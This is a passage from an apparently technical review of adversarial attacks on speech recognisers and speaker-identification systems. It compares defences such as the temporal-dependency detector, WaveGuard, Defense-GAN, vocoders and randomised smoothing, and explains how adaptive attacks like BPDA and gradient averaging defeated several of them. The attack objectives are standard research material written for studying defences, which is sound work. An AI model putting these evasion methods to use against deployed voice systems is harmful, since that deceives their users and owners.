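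minimise ‖qδ‖² + c · ℓ(x + qδ, t)

If every entry of δ is a whole number, rounding cannot remove any of qδ. They perturbed only the samples that the downsampling filter keeps. Averaging is differentiable, so the gradient passes through it directly. For the median filter, they sent the gradient to the sample that supplied the median value, similar to how networks handle max-pooling layers.

| Filter | Attack success, LibriSpeech | Attack success, Common Voice | Relative loudness, LibriSpeech | Relative loudness, Common Voice |
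|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | – | – | −36.1 dB | −35.7 dB |
| Downsampling | 92% | 90% | −21.4 dB | −20.9 dB |
| Median smoothing | 98% | 96% | −23.6 dB | −23.4 dB |
| Quantisation (step 256) | 98% | 100% | −11.0 dB | −9.5 dB |

The relative loudness compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording, and a more negative figure means a quieter perturbation. All three attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time, but they needed louder perturbations. The peak rose from about 1.6% of the recording's to between 6% and 9% for downsampling and median smoothing. Yang and colleagues regard anything from −45 to −15 decibels as tolerable to the ear, and the attack on quantisation was louder than that, with a peak around 30% of the recording's.

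This probably reflects a clumsy attack more than a strong filter. A perturbation built from multiples of 256 must shift any sample it changes by at least 256, even though a much smaller change is often enough to move a sample across a rounding boundary. A later attack on a coarser version of the filter, described below, did not have this restriction and was far quieter.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the weakness of image defences is "very likely to be transferred to the audio domain", and for these filters the conclusion holds up well. Similar filters had already failed against BPDA on images, so their failure on speech can be explained without any property of sound. The attacks' low success rates on spoken commands don't count against the conclusion, because those attacks were not adapted to the filters. If anything, a command classifier should be easier to fool than a speech recogniser,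 since the attacker needs one wrong label instead of a whole sentence.

### Comparing the beginning with the whole

Yang and colleagues thought speech offered an order in time that images lack. A recogniser should transcribe the first half of a genuine sentence much the same way whether it is given that half alone or the whole sentence. In one of their examples, DeepSpeech transcribed a full recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". A typical adversarial perturbation, by contrast, depends on the whole recording. DeepSpeech transcribed one attacked recording as "this is an adversarial example", but its first half as "thes on adequate".

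The detector, known as the temporal-dependency detector, works in four steps:

1. Transcribe the first part of the recording, a fraction k of its length (usually one half).
2. Transcribe the whole recording and keep only the beginning of the text, cut to the same length as the first transcript.
3. Measure the difference between the two texts, for example by their word error rate.
4. Reject the recording if the difference exceeds a threshold.

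The detector needs no training and works with any recogniser. With k = ½, it had an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A small neural network trained to distinguish adversarial from ordinary audio had AUCs of 0.712 and 0.645. The detector also detected every CommanderSong example. Yang and colleagues did not use it on spoken commands, because a single word lasting a second has too little temporal structure.

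The segment attack, one of three adaptive attacks tested, perturbed only the first part of the recording to try to make both transcripts match. It succeeded 2% of the time. The low rate is unsurprising because the untouched part still contains the original words. In one case, the transcript began with the attacker's phrase and ended with fragments of the original sentence.

The concatenation attack, which perturbed the two parts separately and then joined them, failed completely. In one case, the recogniser transcribed the separate pieces as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but its transcript of the joined audio contained most of the original sentence. A network like DeepSpeech transcribes each moment using the sound before and after it, so a perturbation made for one piece alone can stop working when the surrounding audio changes.

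The combination attack was better conceived. It asked for both transcripts at once:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · [ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ)]

where (x + δ)ₖ is the first part of the attacked recording and tₖ the matching part of the target phrase. The edit distance used by the detector has no useful gradient, but this attack doesn't need one. If the recogniser gives the right text for the part and for the whole, the detector finds nothing to object to.

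The table shows the detector's AUC, with word error rate as its measure, depending on which fractions the attacker prepared for.

| Fractions the attacker prepared for | Detector uses ½ | Detector picks between 0.2 and 0.8 at random |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| ½, ⅔ | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| ½, ⅔, ¾ | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| ½, ⅔, ¾, ⅘ | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| ½, ⅔, ¾, ⅘, ⅚ | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.873 |

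When the attacker knew the detector's fraction, the detector did little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues nevertheless judged the random version robust in all cases. That is open to some doubt, because the AUC in the right-hand column fell each time the attacker prepared for another fraction. All five fractions were also at least one half, so the attacker had not prepared for shorter prefixes.

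### How the detector fell

Tramèr and colleagues included the detector among the thirteen defences they re-examined in 2020. They chose it partly because it was the only defence they had seen at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, that did not focus on classifying images.

Tramèr and colleagues had no complaint about the range of the original attacks, and thought the combination attack was almost exactly the right one. But Yang and colleagues had set no limit on the perturbation and still could not always fool the detector, though an attack without a limit should always succeed. This made Tramèr and colleagues confident, before they had run anything themselves, that there was an error somewhere in the evaluation.

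One possible cause was that a single constant c controlled both transcription losses, whereas Tramèr and colleagues would have expected a separate weight for each. Another was the code for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is hard to debug. It starts with a high limit on distortion and lowers it by 10% after every success. Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code, so Tramèr and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

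They wrote the attack again from the description, starting with a single weight and planning to add a second only if they needed it. Gradient descent minimised

L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′ₚᵣₑ), tₚᵣₑ)

where f is the recogniser, x′ₚᵣₑ is the first part of the attacked recording, and tₚᵣₑ is the beginning of the target phrase, cut to the length of whatever the recogniser currently outputs for that part. They took tₚᵣₑ from the target and not from the current transcript of the whole recording. Early in the attack that transcript is still wrong, and pulling the first part towards it would set the two losses against each other.

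The attack lowered the limit on distortion only once the recogniser produced the target phrase and the two texts matched exactly. For the random version of the detector, the attack required success at ¼, ½ and ¾ of the recording at the same time. This also proved enough to fool the detector at the fractions in between.

Every attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector. The detector raised the median ℓ∞ distortion the attack needed from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale of 65,536 values. That increase of 12%, or 1 decibel, would be very hard to hear. Tramèr and colleagues considered the detector not much better than simple defences such as quantisation.

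One weight was enough after all, so the two groups had used nearly the same objective and obtained opposite results. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that subtle differences in implementation can determine whether an attack works. They also observed that adding randomness rarely helps a defence without a principled reason for it.

Two other attacks also succeeded that year. In *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built temporal structure into the perturbation and reported that the results resisted defences of this kind and sounded less noisy to listeners. In *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, Liu and Ditzler (2020) based their attack on the observation that most attacks produce audio with weaker temporal dependency than real speech, a shortcoming that an attacker can correct.

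Researchers still use the detector as a baseline, and it catches attacks that aren't designed to evade it. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) tested it on seven recognisers in four languages. Its AUC averaged 0.95 against Carlini and Wagner's attack. With the threshold set to keep false alarms near 1%, the detector wrongly rejected about 3% of genuine recordings and missed roughly a quarter of the targeted attacks.

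The detector did much worse against untargeted attacks, which are meant only to make the transcript wrong. Its average AUC was 0.74 for PGD, 0.55 for a genetic attack, and 0.78 for the attack from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which removes some frequencies from the speech. An attack that garbles a few scattered words can leave the beginning of a transcript consistent with the whole, so there is less inconsistency to detect.

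Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, found AUCs from 0.81 to 0.96 on newer systems, including OpenAI's Whisper. They excluded recordings of only one or two words, the length of many voice commands, because the method failed completely on them. They also state that every existing detector, including the one they propose, fails against an attack designed for it.

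### The case for treating audio differently

In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) accepted that adaptive attacks had broken input-transformation defences for images, but argued that this did not show such defences would fail for speech. A speech recogniser has more parts than an image classifier, including a feature extractor, a network that handles sequences, and a stage that assembles the text. An attacker who wants a particular sentence must get every letter right both before and after the transformation, whereas an attacker targeting an image classifier only needs both versions to get the same label.

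WaveGuard uses a transformation to detect attacks rather than to repair the recording. It transcribes the original recording and a transformed copy, and rejects the input if the two texts differ by more than a threshold. Hussain and colleagues tried downsampling, quantisation to 6 bits, a filter that weakens very low and very high frequencies, and two transformations from speech processing.

One of these reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram with 80 bands, throws away the phase, and then estimates a waveform from what is left. The other is linear predictive coding (LPC), an old method of compressing speech that treats the voice as a plain source of sound shaped by the throat and mouth. It models each sample as a weighted sum of the previous p samples plus a remainder:

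x(n) = a₁x(n − 1) + … + aₚx(n − p) + e(n)

WaveGuard keeps the weights, which carry most of the phonetic information, and replaces the remainder e(n) with random noise. The main experiments used p = 20.

All five transformations worked very well against attacks that were not designed to evade them. On 100 recordings from Common Voice, each had an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 0.93 or higher against an attack designed to survive playback in a room. The hardest attack to detect was a universal perturbation, a single sound that garbles almost any recording it is added to, with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.97.

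For the adaptive test, they minimised

ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t)

where g is the transformation and no sample may change by more than a set limit. They used BPDA with the identity function as a stand-in for quantisation and filtering. This did not work for the mel and LPC transformations, so they wrote differentiable versions of both, and of downsampling, for the backward pass. The attack ran for 5,000 steps and tightened the limit after each success.

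| Transformation | Limit per sample | Average peak of perturbation | Relative loudness | Target phrase after transformation | AUC of detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – | – |
| Frequency filter | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation (6 bits) | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 81% | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 78% | 0.31 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.94 |
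| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.77 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel and back | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel and back | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mel and back | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 31% | 0.48 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the attacked recordings gave more consistent transcripts than the genuine ones. Fairly quiet perturbations defeated all three simpler transformations. The perturbation needed to defeat the frequency filter was only slightly larger than for an undefended recogniser, with a peak of 92 compared with 81.

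Quantisation to 6 bits has a rounding step of about 1,024, four times the step Yang and colleagues used in their adaptive test. Perturbations with an average peak of 215 still defeated it, at −36.7 decibels. If the samples were evenly spread, about 42% would lie close enough to a rounding boundary for a change of 215 to push them across. Rounding has the same weakness on photographs.

The mel and LPC transformations were much harder to break. Attacks on them needed perturbations roughly 27 to 30 times as large as those that fooled the undefended recogniser, and at −15 to −17 decibels a listener would notice the noise. Hussain and colleagues recommend the mel version for products because it caught the most attacks when they set the threshold to give almost no false alarms. A low false-alarm rate matters for a voice assistant because it receives far more genuine commands than malicious ones.

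WaveGuard presents these results as a contrast with images, but the contrast is narrower than the paper suggests. The transformations similar to image defences also failed on speech, as Yang and colleagues had found. The two that held up come from research on how people produce and hear speech, and nobody had shown that their equivalents fail on images. WaveGuard is therefore better evidence that speech may allow new defences than that existing image defences work better on speech.

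The argument about sentences is also weaker than it sounds. Tramèr and colleagues' attack had to produce the right text from a whole recording and from three overlapping parts of it, which raised the distortion by only 12%. Having to satisfy several transcripts at once is evidently not much of an obstacle. How much of the perturbation survives the transformation seems to matter more, and rebuilding a waveform from 80 mel bands destroys a great deal.

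Even so, the figures for the mel and LPC versions may be too high. With a limit of 500, the attack on the mel version made the recogniser produce the target phrase from the untransformed recording only 34% of the time. Without a defence, an average peak of 81 had been enough to do that every time. Some drop is normal when an attack must also satisfy a second loss, but one this large suggests that the attack had not converged. Estimating the phase takes many repeated steps, and gradients through such long computations are often unreliable. Hussain and colleagues also gave both losses the same weight, and a longer search with different weights might find quieter perturbations. The two transformations look promising, but someone other than their designers needs to test them against a strong attack.

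### Later tests of transformations

In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2021) ran new attacks against WaveGuard that use neither gradients nor any knowledge of the defence. Loud sounds mask quieter ones at nearby frequencies. The attacks find these masked sounds in a recording and either raise them to the edge of audibility or delete them. On Common Voice, the altered recordings gave DeepSpeech a word error rate of about 40%, and WaveGuard's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.56, which is close to guessing.

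Such attacks cannot make a recogniser transcribe a chosen command, so they are less dangerous than the ones WaveGuard had detected. Still, a detector that relies on adversarial examples being fragile will miss stable errors, because the transcripts agree if the recogniser makes the same mistake before and after the transformation.

Wu and Rajan also measured an AUC of only 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, where Hussain and colleagues had reported 0.99 or 1.00. The two figures are not directly comparable because the experiments used different kinds of target. Hussain and colleagues used phrases unrelated to the speech, such as "hey google". Wu and Rajan used the faulty transcripts from their own attacks, which still shared many words with the original sentence. When a transformation undoes such an attack, the text changes less, so the attack is harder to detect. The lower figure shows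 that the near-perfect scores depended on the choice of targets, but it does not show that the first experiment was wrong.

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer used a similar comparison in *DistriBlock* as a second line of defence. Their main detector measures the recogniser's uncertainty about each piece of text, and an adaptive attack defeated it. The attacked recordings were noisy, though, and comparing their transcripts before and after noise removal identified them with an average accuracy of 88% to 97%, depending on which version of the detector the attack had targeted. The attack was not designed to evade this second check, so these figures are open to the same objection as the early results for filters.

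*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports the widest test of audio transformations. It covers 22 transformations, including quantisation, smoothing, downsampling and seven kinds of speech compression, on systems that recognise speakers rather than transcribe words. Most became ineffective once the attack took them into account. Some of the compression methods withstood BPDA, which had worked well against image defences. But a speech codec alters a waveform far more than rounding does, so BPDA's usual approximation may have suited it badly.

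## Five defences compared on speaker identification

Joshi and colleagues compared five defences on one speaker-identification task. They attacked two of them with both BPDA, which approximates the gradient, and the exact gradient, which let them check how well BPDA suited those defences. One defence kept 99.5% accuracy under BPDA and 0.8% under the exact gradient.

### The task and the attacks

The test set has 1,283 recordings of the 40 LibriSpeech speakers, 20 men and 20 women. By a rule of thumb that requires at least 30 errors, this is enough to measure error rates down to about 2.3%, so a difference of one or two percentage points between defences is little evidence that one is better.

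The classifier is an x-vector network, a common design for recognising speakers. It computes a log-mel spectrogram with 80 bands, extracts features from each frame, pools them into one vector for the whole recording, and uses that vector to identify the speaker. Joshi and colleagues first trained it on 6,114 speakers from VoxCeleb2, a much larger collection, then adapted it to the 40 speakers in this task. The task comes from GARD, a DARPA research programme on defending AI against deception.

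Every attack altered the waveform, and any wrong speaker counted as a success. Samples ranged from −1 to 1, and perturbation budgets ranged from 0.0001 to 0.2. The main attack was BIM with seven steps, each a fifth of the budget. Chen and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 decibels for PGD at 0.002 on LibriSpeech recordings. A budget of 0.01 therefore gives about 17 decibels, and at 0.1 the noise is louder than the speech. Joshi and colleagues call perturbations of up to 0.01 imperceptible, but listeners in a test by Koerich and colleagues noticed one at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels.

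The table shows accuracy for the best version of each defence.

| Defence | No attack | BIM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.01 | BIM, 0.1 | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 75.5% | 72.7% | 39.4% | 8.9% | 30.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 18.9% | 96.9% |
| Defense-GAN, approximate gradient | 96.3% | 23.6% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 60.9% |
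| Variational autoencoder, approximate gradient | 98.9% | 67.2% | 12.7% | 0.9% | 56.1% |
| Variational autoencoder, exact gradient | 99.4% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 50.2% |
| Vocoder, approximate gradient | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| Vocoder, exact gradient | 97.0% | 36.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 37.5% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because Carlini and Wagner's attack normally needs a long search and was run here for only ten steps per value of its constant c. Chen and colleagues ran the same attack for 900 to 9,000 steps. FGSM would be even less informative, since the undefended network kept 93.4% accuracy under it at a budget of 0.1.

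### Adversarial training on 160 minutes of speech

At a budget of 0.01, adversarial training scored 39.4% and smoothing 97.7%, but the lower figure is more trustworthy because adversarial training adds no preprocessing before the network, so an ordinary attack follows the exact gradient. The attack used only seven steps, however, and a longer one would probably lower the score further.

The version in the table was trained on PGD examples with budgets drawn at random between 0 and 0.01, and its clean accuracy fell to 75.5%. Training at a fixed budget of 0.001 gave a clean accuracy of 97.2%, and that network kept 90.3% accuracy under BIM at the same budget but only 19.8% at 0.01. PGD training with budgets above 0.01 did not converge. FGSM training at 0.1 produced a network that correctly classified 96.1% of FGSM examples at that budget but only 46.4% of clean recordings, so it had overfitted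 to the attack.

The 40 speakers each supplied about four minutes of training speech, or 160 minutes in all. The loss of clean accuracy may be due more to this shortage of data than to anything specific to audio.

### Defense-GAN on digits and on speech

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed the image defence that Joshi and colleagues adapted. A generator G, trained on clean images, turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. To classify an input x, the defence looks for the z whose picture comes closest,

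z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

and gives the classifier G(z*) instead of x. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points. If the generator can produce only normal-looking digits, the closest one should lack the adversarial perturbation.

Samangouei and colleagues' defence seemed to work almost perfectly on MNIST. One network kept 98.8% accuracy under FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.3 and 98.9% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 21.7% and 14.1% without the defence. Samangouei and colleagues argued that attacks would be difficult because the attacker has to backpropagate through every search step. Athalye and colleagues took the failure of an attack with no limit on perturbation size as a sign that the long search had made the gradient unusable.

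They first avoided the search altogether by choosing z directly:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. The result is an adversarial picture that the generator itself can produce, so a perfect search would return it unchanged. The attack found one for every digit, with perturbations averaging 1.46 times the size needed without a defence. This refutes the idea behind Defense-GAN, but it did not break the program, whose imperfect search moved the pictures slightly and undid the attack. With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues got the actual program down to 55%.

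In a later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) strengthened their attack by looking for generated pictures that would still fool the classifier after small random shifts, so that an imperfect search by the defence could not undo the attack. Accuracy fell to 3% at the same budget, and to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended. The budget was large, an ℓ2 length of about 4.0, which is noticeable on a digit. But the original claim of 98.9% was for an attack with no limit on the size of the change.

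*Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) also shows how much the choice of attack matters. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST was 98.9% under ordinary PGD but 55.0% under BPDA. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 85.2% under PGD and 26.6% under BPDA.

Defense-GAN's 2.8% on speech need not be due to anything specific to sound, because the defence did not withstand strong attacks on images either. The audio version also produced spectrograms that were too smooth. Joshi and colleagues trained a generator on log-mel spectrograms and used it to rebuild each recording in blocks of 80 frames. A voice leaves narrow ridges of energy in a spectrogram, and a generator with a short code for each block probably cannot place every ridge exactly. Squared error counts a misplaced ridge twice, once for the energy missing from the right place and once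 for the energy added in the wrong one, so a blurred block can have a lower error than a sharp one that is slightly off.

The Defense-GAN experiment averaged the rebuilt spectrogram with the original to keep clean accuracy high. Clean accuracy was about 96% with an equal mix, but fell to 72% when the rebuilt version had a weight of three quarters. With an equal mix, half of any change to the log-mel spectrogram reaches the classifier without passing through the generator. The experiment therefore tested a weakened form of Defense-GAN, and a better generator might have done somewhat better.

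### The vocoder under two gradients

The other two generative defences rebuild their input in a single pass, so an attacker can compute an exact gradient. The variational autoencoder encodes the log-mel spectrogram as a compact random code, then decodes it. Joshi and colleagues trained it to recover clean speech from noisy speech, hoping that the code would not preserve a small perturbation.

The vocoder works on the waveform, which it first reduces to a log-mel spectrogram. The Parallel WaveGAN network then generates a new waveform from that spectrogram and a random noise signal as long as the recording. The x-vector network computes its own spectrogram from the new waveform. Unlike the autoencoder, the vocoder hardly affected accuracy on clean recordings, so the classifier needed no retraining.

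The vocoder appeared highly robust to attacks that used the approximate gradient. Accuracy at a budget of 0.01 was 99.5%, and it stayed around 99% when Joshi and colleagues ran attacks of 50 and 100 steps, including PGD with ten random restarts. A seven-step attack with the exact gradient reduced accuracy to 0.8%.

The attack had shown signs of not working properly before anyone computed the exact gradient. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy was 77.2% under one-step FGSM and 92.3% under seven-step BIM, although more steps should lower accuracy further. Raising BIM's budget a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1, lowered accuracy only from 99.4% to 97.2%. Both results match symptoms of a broken test listed by Athalye and colleagues.

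The identity function fails here probably because the vocoder invents its own phase. Suppose that at some moment and frequency the attacked recording contains a component A·e^(iφ), and the vocoder's output contains A·e^(iψ), equally strong but with a different phase. To weaken that component, the gradient at the output calls for a small addition −d·e^(iψ). BPDA adds it to the recording, whose energy at that point becomes

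|A·e^(iφ) − d·e^(iψ)|² ≈ A² − 2Ad · cos(φ − ψ)

If the two phases agree, the energy falls by 2Ad, as intended. If they are unrelated, the cosine is positive as often as negative, so the average change is close to zero. The attack then does little more than add random noise, however many steps it takes.

The autoencoder's results fit this explanation. The autoencoder rebuilds a spectrogram in which each cell corresponds to the same cell of the input, so the identity function is a fair approximation of it. At a budget of 0.01, attacks using the approximate gradient reduced accuracy to 12.7%, and attacks using the exact gradient reduced it to 1.3%, a far smaller gap than for the vocoder.

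Approximate gradients can mislead on images too. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) re-tested a defence that applies a random series of crops, blurs and other changes to each image. They used a ten-class subset of ImageNet and kept only the transformations with exact gradients.

| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy under attack |
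|---|---|
| Small networks trained to imitate the transformations | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 41.3% |
| Exact | 26.1% |

The trained stand-ins did worse than the identity function. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, so the stand-ins could not imitate a crop that moves pixels further. This kind of gap therefore also occurs with images, though the vocoder's is much larger.

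Joshi and colleagues use the approximate attack to represent an attacker who lacks the vocoder's weights. That case is reasonable to consider, but such an attacker need not rely on the identity function. Parallel WaveGAN is a published design, so anyone can train a copy on public recordings and follow the copy's gradient. Joshi and colleagues had two vocoders, trained on different collections of speech, but did not use one to attack the other. Until someone tests such an attack, the 99.5% figure is optimistic even for a defender who keeps the weights secret.

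### The 93% average

The paper's abstract recommends combining the vocoder with smoothing, and reports an average accuracy of 93% under attack, compared with 52% for the undefended system. It also says the attackers have full knowledge of the system and the defence. However, the paper's conclusion makes clear that the 93% was measured against attacks that used the approximate gradient.

Under the twelve attacks, the combined defence of smoothing and the vocoder averages about 93.5% with the approximate gradient and 76.4% with the exact one. Smoothing alone averages 76.0%, so the vocoder adds almost nothing on average against an attacker who knows its weights. Under BIM at 0.01, the combination scores 86.7%, compared with 97.7% for smoothing alone.

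Averaging over these attacks also hides a lot. Five of the twelve are FGSM at different budgets, and a sixth is a perturbation made for a different model. The undefended network kept at least 90% accuracy under all six.

### Smoothing with a single draw of noise

Smoothing has the best results of any defence that did not depend on an approximate gradient. The version in the table adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each recording. Measurements by Chen and colleagues imply a typical speech level of about 0.05, so this noise is roughly 12 decibels louder than the speech. Clean accuracy was still 98.0%, because Joshi and colleagues had fine-tuned the whole network on noise of up to 0.3. Without the noise at test time, the same network scored 0.5% under BIM at 0.01, so the noise itself raised accuracy by 97 points.

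Joshi and colleagues classified only one noisy copy of each recording instead of taking a vote over many, because more copies brought no improvement. Classifying a single copy gives no certified guarantee. They also do not describe averaging the gradient over several draws of the noise, which an attack on a randomised defence should do.

If the noise simply drowned the perturbation, this omission would hardly matter, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, with n inputs and weights of average size m, a perturbation of ε shifts the score by εmn. Independent noise with standard deviation σ mostly cancels out and typically shifts it by about σm√n. The ratio of the two is

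εmn / (σm√n) = ε√n / σ

For a five-second recording, n is 80,000. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the ratio is about 14, so a well-aimed perturbation would affect the output of a linear model far more than noise 20 times its size. A neural network is not linear, and training on loud noise may have made this one much less sensitive. If it did not, the attack failed because it never found the right direction.

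Two randomised image defences failed against attacks that averaged over their randomness. One defence randomly switches off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The other defence randomly resizes and pads the picture. Its accuracy was 32.8% under its designers' strongest attack and 0.0% under an attack that used averaging.

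Even an attack that averages over a defence's randomness may not reveal how weak the defence is. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned their random-transformation defence to be as robust as possible, and it kept 70.8% accuracy under a standard attack of this kind. Their own attack, which used a different loss and a better optimiser, reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

Chen and colleagues added random noise to the input of a different speaker recogniser. It kept between 76% and 81% accuracy under PGD at 0.002 when the attacker ignored the noise. Their adaptive attacks, which averaged over randomness, defeated most of the transformations they tested. Most of the randomised transformations still withstood attackers who could only query the system.

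Another reason for doubt is that Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no fixed budget, fooled the smoothed network only 3% of the time because the search was short. The seven-step BIM result may be more reliable, but a long attack with averaged gradients might lower the 97.7% figure, so it can't yet be treated as the robust accuracy of smoothing on speech.

Telling 40 known speakers apart is also an easy task. Joshi and colleagues also tried speaker verification, on about 37,000 pairs of recordings, with exact gradients through the vocoder. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common. Guessing gives 50%.

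| Defence | No attack | BIM, 0.0001 | BIM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Vocoder | 3.1% | 24.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Noise of 0.1, then vocoder | 21.3% | 22.3% | 27.9% | 49.5% |

The noise still protected against quiet attacks, but it raised the error rate on clean recordings nearly tenfold. Louder noise had lowered identification accuracy by only two points.

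### Vocoders in front of a speech recogniser

Much the same team (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tried the vocoder and smoothing on transcription in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*. They attacked two recognisers, DeepSpeech 2 and the more modern Espresso, on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. At the University of Southern California, Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on DeepSpeech 2 in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*. They compared Parallel WaveGAN with MelGAN, a vocoder that takes no random input, and also tried adding noise to the mel spectrogram before MelGAN turned it back into sound.

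The table gives word error rates for DeepSpeech 2 at a budget of 0.01, so lower is better.

| Defence | Żelasko and colleagues, 7 steps | Mehlman and colleagues, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 115.4% |
| Smoothing | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| Parallel WaveGAN, attacker lacks the vocoder | 32.1% | – |
| Parallel WaveGAN, attacker has the vocoder | 76.7% | 41.7% |
| MelGAN | – | 104.0% |
| MelGAN with added noise | – | 65.6% |

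Both studies found smoothing much weaker in speech recognition than in speaker identification. Żelasko and colleagues could use noise of only 0.01, because noise of 0.1 pushed the error rate to 70% or more even without an attack. A speech recogniser has to identify each word from a fraction of a second of sound, while a speaker classifier can combine evidence from the whole recording.

The results for Parallel WaveGAN are harder to reconcile. Żelasko and colleagues found, as in speaker identification, that most of the protection disappeared once the attacker could follow the gradient through the vocoder. They tested this only on DeepSpeech 2, because Espresso was too large. The exception was a targeted attack that hides its noise under louder sounds. With gradient access through the vocoder, this attack made the recogniser get nearly all of the original sentence wrong (a 97.6% error rate)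 but did not make it produce the attacker's phrase. The error rate against that phrase was 93.0%, compared with 5.1% for the undefended system. A longer search might well have produced the phrase, since the main stage of this attack ran for at most 100 steps, while Hussain and colleagues used 5,000 against their similar mel transformation.

Mehlman and colleagues measured an error rate of only 41.7% for the same type of vocoder, although their attack took many more steps. They had fine-tuned their recogniser on speech from the vocoder, which gave it an advantage, but MelGAN had the same advantage and gave almost no protection. This suggests that turning speech into a mel spectrogram and back does not by itself stop an informed attacker, and that Parallel WaveGAN's better score has another cause.

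Mehlman and colleagues suggest that randomness may partly explain Parallel WaveGAN's result. The vocoder takes fresh random noise on every run, so the attacker's gradient changes slightly at each step. They report that running the attack for 250 or 500 steps made little difference. This doesn't rule out a gradient problem, because extra steps also failed to help against the vocoder in speaker identification, where the gradient was at fault. When they averaged the gradient over five runs against MelGAN with added noise, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 63.3% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They don't report the same test for Parallel WaveGAN, so its 41.7% error rate may be due as much to a noisy gradient as to the vocoder.

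## Randomised smoothing and what an audio certificate covers

The attacks in the earlier experiments give only upper limits on robust accuracy. The theorem behind randomised smoothing can give a lower limit, which holds against every perturbation below a certain size. The theorem does not depend on the input being an image, so it applies to audio unchanged. So far, though, audio certificates cover only very faint perturbations, and some cover changes to a spectrogram rather than to the sound itself.

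### The theorem and its proof

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input x, and define a smoothed classifier g that returns whichever label f gives most often. Suppose f gives the top label with probability at least p, and p is above ½. Then g gives the same label for every x + δ with

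‖δ‖₂ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because a normal variable is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time. With σ = 0.01, a label that the classifier assigns to 90% of the noisy copies therefore has a certified radius of 0.0128, and one that it assigns to 99% has a radius of 0.0233.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits what we know, which is only that f gives the top label on a share p of the noisy copies of x. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and wants as many as possible to cross into another label's territory. Cohen and colleagues show that the most vulnerable classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To leave a share p of the copies on the right side, that boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move it is closer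 by ‖δ‖₂, and the share of copies still on the right side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well.

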